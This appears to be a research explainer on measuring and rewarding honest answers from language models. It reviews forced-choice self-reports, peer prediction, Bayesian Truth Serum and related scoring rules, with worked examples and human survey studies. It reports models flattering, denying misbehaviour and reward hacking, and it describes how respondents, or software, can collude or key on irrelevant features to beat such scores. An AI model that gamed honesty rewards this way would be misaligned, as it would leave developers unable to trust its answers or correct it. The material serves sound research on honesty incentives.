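Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. The instruction to impress produced a statistically significant shift in all 45 on ordinary rating scales, but in only four with matched pairs. Answers in the paired format generally matched the invented people's assigned personalities somewhat less closely, though most correlations were still above 0.5. This may be partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 paired answers.

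The models in this experiment were told to fake their answers, and each model's prompt described its assigned personality. The format therefore limited how much the models distorted a description they could read. No one has yet shown that it does the same for tendencies that models have never seen described.

Blandfort and Pawar described two situations to a model and asked in which one it would be more likely to misbehave. Rankings from these choices correlated with measured behaviour at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports. On PropensityBench, where every model flatly denied misbehaving, the correlation was still 0.21. On reward hacking it was only 0.06.

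The three frontier models did much better at these comparisons when they reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 5's correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.42, GPT-5.5's from 0.12 to 0.39 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.01 to 0.45. Their direct self-reports remained poor even with reasoning, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.12.

The gain may not come from candour, since comparing two situations may be easier than estimating a percentage. It also doesn't show self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the choices mostly reflect what models know about AI assistants in general, because the generic question also did better than the direct one. And a ranking doesn't measure how often a model gives way. A model that gives way 5% of the time on algebra and 10% on law could make the same choice as one that gives way 50% and 90% of the time.

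## Rewarding answers by comparing them with other answers

Deniable formats and forced choices make honest answers less awkward, but they don't reward them. Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers more than dishonest ones, as long as the respondent expects the others to be honest.

Paying people to agree with one another is simpler but can reward the wrong answer. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) consider a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a payment for agreement would encourage her to say she was satisfied too. A language model that had found an error in a widely accepted answer would be in the same position. Miller and colleagues propose paying the buyer according to how well her report forecasts the next customer's, which requires a way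 of scoring forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If her payment equalled the probability she had given to the actual weather, she would be tempted to exaggerate, because she could expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%.

The logarithmic scoring rule removes this temptation by paying the natural logarithm of that probability instead. A forecaster who gives rain a probability q earns ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected score is

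p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p, so she does best by stating what she believes. With a belief of 70%, she expects −0.611 if she says 70%, −0.693 if she says 50% and −0.765 if she says 90%.

Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Logarithmic scores are never positive, but the organiser can add a constant to every score, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which forecast has the highest expected score. Miller and colleagues also discuss two other strictly proper rules, the quadratic and the spherical, and find that none is clearly best overall. The main drawback of the logarithmic rule is that its penalties have no limit. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% to something that then happens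 scores −6.9.

### From a report to a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' method, each respondent reports only what she observed, without stating any probabilities. The organiser uses her report to forecast another respondent's report, then scores that forecast against what the other respondent actually says.

Suppose a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. A diner's impression of her meal is "high" with probability 0.8 if the restaurant is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The diners and the operator of the website that collects their reviews all know these probabilities, but nobody knows whether the restaurant is good.

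Before anyone eats there, the chance of a high impression is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. After a high impression, the chance that the restaurant is good rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.55 = 0.727, so the chance that a second diner also has a high impression is

0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.

After a low impression, the chance that the restaurant is good falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.45 = 0.222, and the chance that the second diner has a high impression is

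0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.3 = 0.411.

The website therefore treats a report of "high" as a forecast of 66.4% and a report of "low" as a forecast of 41.1%. The first diner's score depends on both reports:

| First diner's report | Score if the second diner says "high" | Score if the second diner says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | −0.410 | −1.090 |
| "Low" | −0.889 | −0.530 |

Suppose the first diner had a high impression and expects the second to be honest. If she reports honestly, she scores 0.664 × (−0.410) + 0.336 × (−1.090) = −0.639 on average. If she falsely reports "low", she averages −0.768. If she had a low impression instead, she would average −0.677 by being honest and −0.810 by lying.

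An honest report earns her a higher reward because the website uses it to make the forecast that matches her own belief, and the scoring rule favours that forecast. She doesn't have to do these calculations herself, as long as she trusts the website to do them correctly.

In this example, paying for agreement would also have worked, because a diner with a low impression thinks there is a 59% chance that the second diner will say "low" too. Miller and colleagues give an example where it fails, in which the chance of a high impression is 0.85 for a good product and 0.45 for a bad one. Somebody with a low impression then still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next person will say "high", so paying for agreement would encourage her to lie. They calculate that the logarithmic rule gives her a higher expected score for an honest "low" (−0.69) than for a false "high" (−0.75).

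### What the method assumes

The website could convert reports into forecasts only because it had the common prior, the probabilities every diner started with. If a diner has information the website lacks, the incentive to report honestly can reverse.

Suppose she knows the chef and privately gives the restaurant a 90% chance of being good. After a poor meal, she would still put that chance at 72%, and the chance that the next diner says "high" at 66%. Honestly answering "low" would commit her to a 41.1% forecast that the next diner says "high", which she thinks is much too low, while falsely answering "high" would commit her to 66.4%, almost exactly her own estimate. She therefore expects a higher score from lying (−0.641) than from honesty (−0.767).

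Miller and colleagues suggest letting respondents also report such private beliefs, preferably before they try the product, since they may unconsciously revise their beliefs afterwards. They also suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. A site could count how many earlier products received about 70% favourable reviews, how many received about 60%, and so on. Estimating the prior this way is reasonable for restaurants or exam questions, but harder for a question unlike any that respondents have answered before.

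The signals must also change respondents' beliefs about one another. If diners had a high impression 80% of the time in both good and bad restaurants, "high" and "low" would produce the same forecast and earn the same score, so a diner would gain nothing by telling the truth. Miller and colleagues show that when products of different quality produce different patterns of impressions, this happens only by coincidence. The problem is more serious for a question about one language model's private tendencies, because the other models may know nothing about them.

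Their basic model also assumes that diners' impressions are independent given the restaurant's quality. Two diners who had read the same glowing review might agree because of the review rather than the food. The guarantee also holds for each diner only if the others are honest. Diners who can talk to each other may agree on a lie that pays them all more.

Finally, the scores must be worth enough to outweigh any reason to lie. Suppose the restaurant's owner offers a diner £1 for a false "high" after a poor meal. Lying lowers her score by 0.133 points on average, so she earns more by being honest only if each point is worth more than about £7.50. Discouraging laziness takes larger payments. A diner who never visits the restaurant and always says "high" scores −0.716 on average, compared with −0.656 if she eats there and reports honestly. If she values the time and effort of a visit at £1, a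 point must be worth about £17 to make the visit worthwhile.

Miller and colleagues show that the organiser can always outweigh a cost or bribe of known size by multiplying the scores. With a language model, the competing motive might be a habit of pleasing users, which earlier training rewarded, and a developer has no obvious way to measure the strength of that habit in points.

### Asking for a prediction as well

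Lu, Xu and colleagues write in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that researchers have seen the need to know the prior as a major obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. The paper describes two main ways around it. The organiser can give respondents many similar tasks and learn from the reports how people's answers are correlated, or can ask each respondent what she expects the others to say.

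Both approaches work best for simple answers such as ratings. For written reviews, Lu and colleagues use a language model in place of the missing prior. The model estimates how probable one review is given another, and a review scores well if it makes the other easier to predict. In a test on reviews of conference papers, average scores fell when GPT-4's reviews replaced human ones, and fell further with GPT-3.5's.

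Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), which Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2004, asks each respondent to answer a question and estimate what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Respondents must still have a common prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use BTS as a training reward, set out its two parts. An information score pays for the answer:

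information score = ln(actual share / predicted share).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions, which comes from averaging their logarithms. Suppose 30% of respondents admit to something, and the predicted shares are 15% for "yes" and 85% for "no". Each "yes" scores ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.693, and each "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.194. "Yes" scores higher, even though fewer people gave that answer, because it was twice as common as predicted.

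A prediction score rewards a respondent for an accurate estimate. For each possible answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds up the results. This is the logarithmic rule applied to the whole group's answers and adjusted so that a perfect prediction scores 0. In the same example, a respondent who predicted 25% "yes" scores −0.006, and one who predicted 15% scores −0.072.

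Each respondent's total score is the information score plus a weight times the prediction score. When the weight is 1, all the respondents' totals add up to zero, so one respondent can score higher only if others score lower.

### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

A respondent doesn't know which answer will be more common than predicted, but her own experience is a clue. By Dawes's reasoning, a respondent who has done something should give a higher estimate of how common it is than an otherwise similar person who hasn't. The group's average prediction includes the estimates of people who haven't, so she should expect it to be too low. Someone who hasn't done it can reason the same way about "no", so each of them expects her own true answer to be more common than predicted.

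The restaurant example shows how this works in numbers. Suppose a large crowd of diners answer honestly, and each predicts the share of "high" answers from her own impression. Those with a high impression predict 66.4%, and those with a low one predict 41.1%. If the restaurant is good, 80% will say "high", which is more than either group predicted. If it is bad, only 30% will, which is less than either group predicted. The information scores are as follows, with the last two columns showing what a diner can expect when she doesn't know which case applies:

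| Answer | If the restaurant is good | If it is bad | Expected after a high impression | Expected after a low impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.283 | −0.459 | 0.080 | −0.294 |
| "Low" | −0.632 | 0.341 | −0.367 | 0.125 |

Honest answers have the higher expected score in both of the last two columns. The website could calculate every diner's score from the answers and predictions alone, without knowing that good restaurants please 80% of diners or that half of new restaurants are good.

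The crowd has to be large because each respondent's own answer counts towards the actual share. Suppose there are five respondents and the average prediction for "yes" is 15%. If only one person says "yes", the actual share is 20%, so she earns a positive score of ln(0.20 / 0.15) = 0.288, even though nobody agreed with her. Mytsyk and colleagues list later versions that fix this for small groups, and a simpler one, the Peer Truth Serum, that does not use predictions.

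BTS rewards people for reporting what they think or have seen, whether or not it is correct. For Mytsyk and colleagues, a language model's honest answer is likewise the one that reflects the belief it acquired in training, which may be false. A developer who wants the correct answer to a factual question therefore needs a further step.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to find out which answer is right. Its "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that a larger share of respondents gave than respondents predicted.

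Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in the study said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who said no probably knew this. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share fell short of it, so the correct answer, "no", was surprisingly popular.

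Prelec and colleagues explain this by imagining two worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't and 60% say yes. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the actual share is 60%, it is lower than predicted, which indicates that "no" is correct. A majority vote would give "yes" in both worlds.

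Prelec and colleagues show that giving more weight to answers people say they are confident in can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They use an idealised version of the Philadelphia question and another about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table gives the figures from their model and average predictions calculated from those figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
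|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those can get both right. The predictions differ because people start out thinking "yes" is more likely for Philadelphia than for Columbia, and because a false "yes" would be much more common for Philadelphia.

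The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

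The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. With predictions so close to an even split, the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

The art prices show how the rule can correct mistakes that come from a shared assumption. Most people know that expensive artworks are rare, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise a piece. Each guess may be sensible, but a vote counts that assumption once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

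The rule cannot create knowledge the group lacks. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, there would be no informed minority to find. Whether a group of language models contains such a minority depends on how much their errors overlap.

BTS and the surprisingly popular rule use the same comparison for different purposes. BTS rewards individuals, so it can be used for questions whose honest answers differ from person to person. The surprisingly popular rule chooses one answer for the whole group, which makes sense only if everyone is answering a question about the same fact. In the earlier example, "yes" was surprisingly popular because 30% of respondents admitted to something and the prediction was 15%, but that doesn't mean every respondent had done it.

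The rule also gives respondents no incentive to be honest. A respondent who wants "yes" to win can vote for it and dishonestly predict that few others will, which makes the "yes" votes look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest adding BTS payments to discourage this, because a dishonest prediction lowers the respondent's prediction score.

### Psychologists admitting to bad practice

Prelec and two colleagues used BTS in a 2012 survey of academic psychologists at major American universities. They emailed 5,964 people and received 2,155 responses. The anonymous survey asked respondents whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, ranging from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data.

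All the respondents knew that the researchers would donate to charity on their behalf. The researchers told one group that the size of its donation would depend on how truthful its answers were, according to a scoring system published in the journal *Science*. They gave this group a link to the article but did not explain the formula. The donations did depend on the BTS scores.

| Practice | Admitted without BTS | Admitted with BTS |
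|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After correction for testing ten practices, only the increases for early stopping and for presenting unexpected findings as if they had been predicted were statistically significant. BTS tended to increase the odds of admission proportionally more for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. This would be expected if BTS reduced false denials, since people have more reason to deny worse conduct. But the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant without the item on data falsification, which very few people admitted.

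The survey also asked what percentage of other psychologists had used each practice, and what percentage of those who had would admit it. These answers give another way to estimate how common a practice is. If 20% of respondents admit to something, and respondents think only half of those who have done it would admit it, the estimate is 40%. For falsifying data, the researchers combined three figures (the admission rate, the average guess about colleagues and this derived estimate) to get 9%, about five times the admission rate with BTS.

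That 9% figure depends largely on psychologists' opinions of one another, which may be too cynical. The admission rates can't be checked, because nobody knows the true rates. More admissions are evidence of greater honesty only if people rarely confess to things they haven't done. That is plausible for falsifying data, but less obvious for a practice that most respondents consider acceptable.

### The scoring or the instructions

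Respondents in the BTS group had not seen the formula explained, so it could influence them only through their belief that honesty would be rewarded. An announcement that an algorithm could detect lies might have had the same effect even if the scores had been random. BTS can also change a survey in other ways, such as by offering extra money and making people think about how others would answer.

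In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to separate these influences. The study was a registered report, so they submitted the design and planned analysis for approval before collecting data. They asked 706 people in the UK to respond on a seven-point scale to seven statements about topics such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility. Schoenegger had found in an earlier study that BTS changed the answers to four of these statements.

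They assigned people at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Truth-telling announcement | Chance of a £1 bonus | When they predicted others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | After all seven items |
| Extra money | No, told that answers would receive a "quality score" | Yes | After all seven items |
| Prediction | No | No | Alongside each item |
| BTS | Yes | Yes | Alongside each item |

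The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven items, though the p-value for one item was 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. The average difference was somewhat smaller than in the earlier study, and the researchers counted the result as a failed replication. They cautioned that their sample was too small to detect weaker effects that might still matter.

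The comparison between the BTS and extra-money groups is the most informative about the instructions, because the researchers based the bonus on the same kind of score in both. The groups' answers differed significantly on two items, so the announcement or the timing of the predictions may have had some influence. The prediction task may also have an effect by itself, since the prediction group differed from the control group on one item. These differences are weak evidence because they did not appear in two other statistical tests that the researchers had also planned in advance.

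The study had no measure of which answers were honest. Most people probably have little reason to lie about whether determinism is true, so BTS may have had little dishonesty to remove.

*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), a later registered report, used more sensitive statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." It measured how much 877 people from six mainly English-speaking countries agreed with ten statements about social groups, men and women, and older people. In two BTS groups, participants read that an algorithm would score how truthfully they answered and that the top-scoring half would earn a bonus. A control group received only the ordinary payment. The researchers predicted that the BTS groups would agree more with the undesirable statements.

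The BTS groups agreed less than the control group, averaging 23.1 and 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0. The difference was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations, but clearly distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.22 to 0.49). All three groups had to predict other people's answers after each question, so the prediction task cannot explain the difference. The announcement, the bonus or both must have changed the answers.

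Neville and Williams suggest that knowing an algorithm would scrutinise their answers may have made participants more eager to say what they thought the researchers wanted. But the researchers may also have misjudged which answers were socially desirable. For example, the view that younger people are usually more productive at work might be conventional among the young, well-educated participants. In that case, those who disagreed may have been thinking more carefully or answering more honestly. The experiment does not show which explanation is right because, as in the survey of psychologists, there was no independent record of what participants believed.

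Tests are more useful when researchers know what honest answers should look like. Neville and Williams describe large online experiments by Frank and colleagues in 2017 that supported BTS. The experiments used coin flips and dice rolls, where the expected share of each result is known even though nobody can check an individual's report. These results don't guarantee that BTS works for questions about prejudice or misconduct, because people have more reason to be ashamed of their answers.

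There is some evidence that the scores can influence people without any announcement. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested BTS in several studies, mostly with questionnaires about what people recognised. Schoenegger and Verheyen recount that in one of these studies, the researchers gave 27 participants BTS payments without explaining how they calculated them or asking for honesty, and the incentive to tell the truth still worked. Weaver and Prelec also found that participants became more truthful as they received feedback on their earnings.

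Neville and Williams tried to build on that finding by paying one of their BTS groups half of its possible bonus midway through the survey. The early payment made no detectable difference, but participants could learn very little from a single payment about which of their answers had earned it. A language model trained on BTS scores would receive far more feedback, and the scores could change its behaviour whether or not it believed an announcement about the algorithm.

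## How respondents can collude or settle on empty answers

Respondents who learn from their scores may learn strategies other than telling the truth. In the restaurant example, honest diners score −0.656 on average. If everyone says "high" whatever the food was like, all the reports match and each diner scores −0.410. A diner who said "low" instead would score −0.889, so nobody gains by switching alone. "Always low" is also stable, since each diner scores −0.530 and a lone "high" would score −1.090. Both strategies score better than honesty, even though diners could follow them without tasting the food.

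These are uninformative equilibria, because the reports don't depend on what anybody observed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why a scheme that only compares reports with each other always has some. If nobody else's report depends on the food, a diner has no reason to base hers on it. The designer can't remove every such equilibrium, but can try to reward them less than honesty or make them harder to reach.

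### Paying for near-agreement

Jurca and Faltings (2014) explain in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that when a scheme compares each yes/no report with only one other, at least one of the two unanimous answers pays more than honesty. In their example, customers rate a plumber. Customers whose reports match earn $1.54 each for reporting good work and $2.62 each for reporting bad work, while those whose reports differ earn nothing. Honest customers average about $1.40. If they all report bad work, each earns $2.62, even though three-quarters of jobs go well. Honest customers sometimes disagree, so their average can't reach the larger of the two payments.

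Jurca and Faltings's solution uses at least four respondents and pays each one when all but one of the others give the same report as she does. Suppose four diners visit the restaurant, and each earns £1 if exactly two of the other three give her answer. After a high impression, an honest diner expects to earn 33p by saying "high" and 19p by saying "low". After a low impression, she expects 36p for "low" and 23p for "high". Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium, but a unanimous group earns nothing. Adding a penny for anyone who contradicts three unanimous diners makes unanimity unstable, because each diner would gain by switching her answer.

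Under these payments, the diners still have another way to lie without losing money. If all four invert their answers, saying "high" after a poor meal and "low" after a good one, they earn exactly as much as honest diners. Raising the payment for "low" to £1.65 breaks this equilibrium, because a diner with a low impression in an inverting group would then expect 38p from saying "low" and 36p from saying "high". But a diner with a high impression in an honest group now gains less than 2p by telling the truth. To give her a stronger incentive, the website has to scale up all the payments. Jurca and Faltings likewise find that making honesty the only equilibrium can cost much more than making it the best-paying one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) keeps the other equilibria but makes honesty pay more.

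Diners can still agree on different roles. If three always say "high" and one always says "low", the three earn £1 each and the fourth earns 1p. The fourth would average 45p if everyone were honest, so she may refuse to take part. But if the other three can share their winnings with her, all four can earn more than they would by being honest.

Jurca and Faltings prove that if diners compare impressions after the meal and before reporting, no payments can make honesty strictly better for each of them, because a diner who already knows what the others will say faces the same choice of payments whatever she tasted. If only some respondents collude and the rest are honest, suitable payments can often make honesty best for each colluder, whatever the other colluders do, but this is impossible when more than half collude. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, protection cost almost nothing extra when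 less than a third of respondents colluded, and the cost rose exponentially above that.

One person with several accounts is a harder problem, because she cares only about their total earnings. Jurca and Faltings show that a single independent honest report is enough in principle to keep her reporting honestly from every account, but the payments can be too large to be practical.

### What people did when they were paid this way

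Gao, Mao and colleagues tested payments of this type in an online game in *Trick or Treat* (2014). The players took the role of children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be of type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's, or type B, where 70% were. The other sweets in both types were gummy bears. Each child secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid each child according to everyone's claims.

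In the versions with peer payments, groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to her average payment per round. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games, and the researchers excluded 37 games in which somebody lost their connection. They inferred each player's strategy from her sweets and claims using a statistical model, and a simpler method gave almost identical results.

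| Version | Average pay for honesty | Pay for an empty agreement | Games that settled on it | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, one matching answer pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 (all "M&M's") | 46% | About 5% |
| Three players, both matching answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 (all "gummy bears") | 36% | Under 4% |
| Four players, no stable unanimous answer | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
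| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

In the second version, some players said afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears because these were slightly more common overall, at 55%, although the researchers had hoped that equal payments would make it hard to agree on an answer. The four-player payments discouraged empty agreements but didn't make players honest. When there was no stable unanimous answer, more than half the players used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand.

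Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. In the three peer-payment versions with a reported figure, between 15% and 20% of players were. These individual rates are a fairer comparison than the shares of games, because a game counts as honest only if every player in it is. Even by this measure, peer payments appear to have made honesty much rarer.

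The experiment was a hard test for peer prediction. Honest reporting took no effort, so players on a flat payment had no reason to misreport out of laziness. The instructions also said that false claims were acceptable, and the same players met repeatedly, which made coordination easier. Other evidence is mixed. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 2014 study in which empty agreements did not seem to be a problem, but that study offered many possible answers, which would have made it harder for respondents to agree on one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasts. The online participants in every group did worse than random guessing, so the attempt provided no convincing evidence either way.

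### Comparing answers across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a different remedy in 2013, for respondents who each complete several similar tasks. It rewards two respondents when their answers to the same task match and penalizes them when their answers to different tasks match. For example, two diners might each review several restaurants for a website. The website picks one restaurant that both reviewed and gives each diner 1 point if their answers match. It then compares the first diner's answer about another restaurant with the second diner's answer about yet another, and deducts 1 point from each if those match. The diners don't know which reviews the website will use for each comparison.

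Honest diners agree about the same restaurant 63% of the time. Their answers about two different restaurants match only by chance, with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Each diner therefore earns 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average.

If both diners always say "high", they agree every time, whether the restaurants are the same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A diner who always says "high" and has an honest partner also scores 0, because her partner says "high" 55% of the time in both comparisons. Random guessing scores 0 too. When there are only two possible answers and diners tend to agree, no strategies score higher than honesty. The website doesn't need to know how many restaurants are good or how often good ones please people.

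This guarantee can fail with three or more answers. Suppose two teachers mark essays "poor", "fair" or "good", and use these marks 30%, 30% and 40% of the time when they are honest. When one thinks an essay is poor, the other is more likely than usual to think it fair. If both mark honestly, they agree on 62% of essays, compared with 34% by chance, so they score 0.28. If both write "fair" for every essay they consider poor or fair, they agree on 84%, compared with 52% by chance, so they score 0.32, even though their marks no longer distinguish poor essays from fair ones.

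Shnayder and colleagues show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works if, when one respondent sees an answer, every other answer becomes less likely for their partner. This is plausible for questions such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not for grades. The researchers checked 104 peer-graded questions from online courses, with 325,523 assessments in total. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of the questions with more than three.

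Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Poor" and "fair" then match, so the teachers earn 0.32 whether they report honestly or merge the two marks. Under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the essays earns strictly less. However, the teachers also have no incentive to distinguish poor essays from fair ones. About half of the course questions had such interchangeable marks.

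The designer must know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from the reports. The number of tasks needed for Shnayder and colleagues' estimate grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from five possible answers to ten could require eight times as many tasks.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain these methods in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. For every pair of possible reports x and y, the calculation takes the probability P(x, y) that they occur together and compares it with the probability expected by chance:

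mutual information = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

If the reports are independent, the result is 0. For two honest diners it is 0.032.

Processing a report can't increase the information it contains, so a respondent who merges two answers, adds random errors or ignores her impression can only reduce the mutual information or leave it unchanged. If the teachers merge "poor" and "fair", their mutual information falls from 0.243 to 0.237. A payment based on mutual information would therefore discourage the merging that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, with enough questions, honesty is each respondent's best strategy under such a payment, whatever the others do.

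This also explains why "always high" scores so well under Miller and colleagues' rule. The honest average of −0.656 equals the mutual information of 0.032 minus 0.688, which measures how unpredictable the second diner's report was to begin with. One diner can't change that unpredictability, but a group can eliminate it by agreeing to always report the same thing. This raises their scores even though their reports no longer contain any information.

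Qiu and colleagues' score for language models corrects for this by subtracting how predictable the other answer already was. They prove that honesty then scores at least as high as any other equilibrium if the respondents have a common prior. In BTS, a group whose members all say "high" and predict that everyone will say it gets an information score of 0, compared with about 0.100 for honest diners. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that no answering rule shared by the whole group can produce a higher information score than honesty. But in the version of BTS where respondents' total scores add up to zero, an honest group scores no higher overall than a group that gives empty answers.

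### What the multi-task guarantees assume

The standard theory assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same source and that each respondent uses one strategy for all of them (*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, 2026). But a respondent who sees the whole batch before answering could let her answer about one restaurant depend on her impressions of the others. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines such strategies under a multi-task rule that otherwise makes honesty the best response whatever the others do. With such strategies, honesty remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer always the best response, nor is it guaranteed to score higher than uninformative strategies. This matters for language models because a developer may put many questions in a single prompt.

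*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that for honesty to be best whatever the other respondent does, a useful rule needs at least 2n tasks, where n is the number of possible answers. Five possible grades would therefore require ten tasks. The paper also gives a rule that works with exactly 2n. If one respondent chooses from three grades and the other from five, no finite number of tasks is enough to give both a useful incentive.

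Respondents' impressions are often more detailed than the answers a form allows. A diner who thinks a meal was slightly above average may have to choose between "high" and "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that the designer's intended cutoff between the two may not be an equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest diners might then gain by being a little stricter or more lenient than the instructions say. Simply paying for agreement does worse, because its honest equilibrium is unstable and small departures can lead respondents away from it.

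These guarantees also concern average scores, so they assume that twice the score is worth twice as much to the respondent. That assumption fails if, say, only the top half of respondents receive a bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty gives a better chance of reaching every possible score, so that honesty would be the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. The paper focuses on simple agreement-based rules because this stronger guarantee is hard to achieve with complicated ones.

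### Inverted and irrelevant answers

If both diners invert every answer, their answers match as often as before, both on the same restaurant and across different ones. They therefore still earn 0.125, although the website now recommends the bad restaurants. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium without knowing the prior can't always pay honest respondents strictly more than respondents who all relabel their answers in the same way. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) restates this limit and proposes learning the prior over several rounds.

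Shnayder and colleagues consider inversion unlikely in practice, because people would have to coordinate and would gain nothing. A website that knows the prior can also penalise inversion. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, a group that inverts its answers scores −0.668 on average, slightly below the −0.656 for honest answers, because "high" should be the more common report under the prior.

Respondents have a stronger reason to coordinate on an irrelevant feature. Suppose half of all restaurants have tablecloths, regardless of food quality, and both diners say "high" when they see one. They always agree about the same restaurant and agree about different restaurants half the time, so without tasting the food they earn 0.5, four times as much as honest diners. Their reports also have a mutual information of 0.693, compared with 0.032 for honest reports, so paying diners based on mutual information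 makes the problem worse.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem affects any rule that uses only the respondents' reports and is designed without prior knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish opinions about food from opinions about tablecloths. Reports about another feature can earn at least as much as honest reports about one quality. If that feature takes less effort to observe, every respondent can be better off reporting it.

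Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that respondents could base their answers on a feature calculated from an item's written description. For example, two diners could say "high" whenever a restaurant's name has an even number of letters. People would probably find this awkward, but software could do it easily. Shnayder and colleagues show that Correlated Agreement gives respondents no reason to switch from honest answers to such a feature if honest answers earn more than any such feature could. That requires opinions to be strongly correlated between respondents and to vary a great deal between tasks. The diners' impressions are far too noisy to meet this condition.

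### Checking some of the answers

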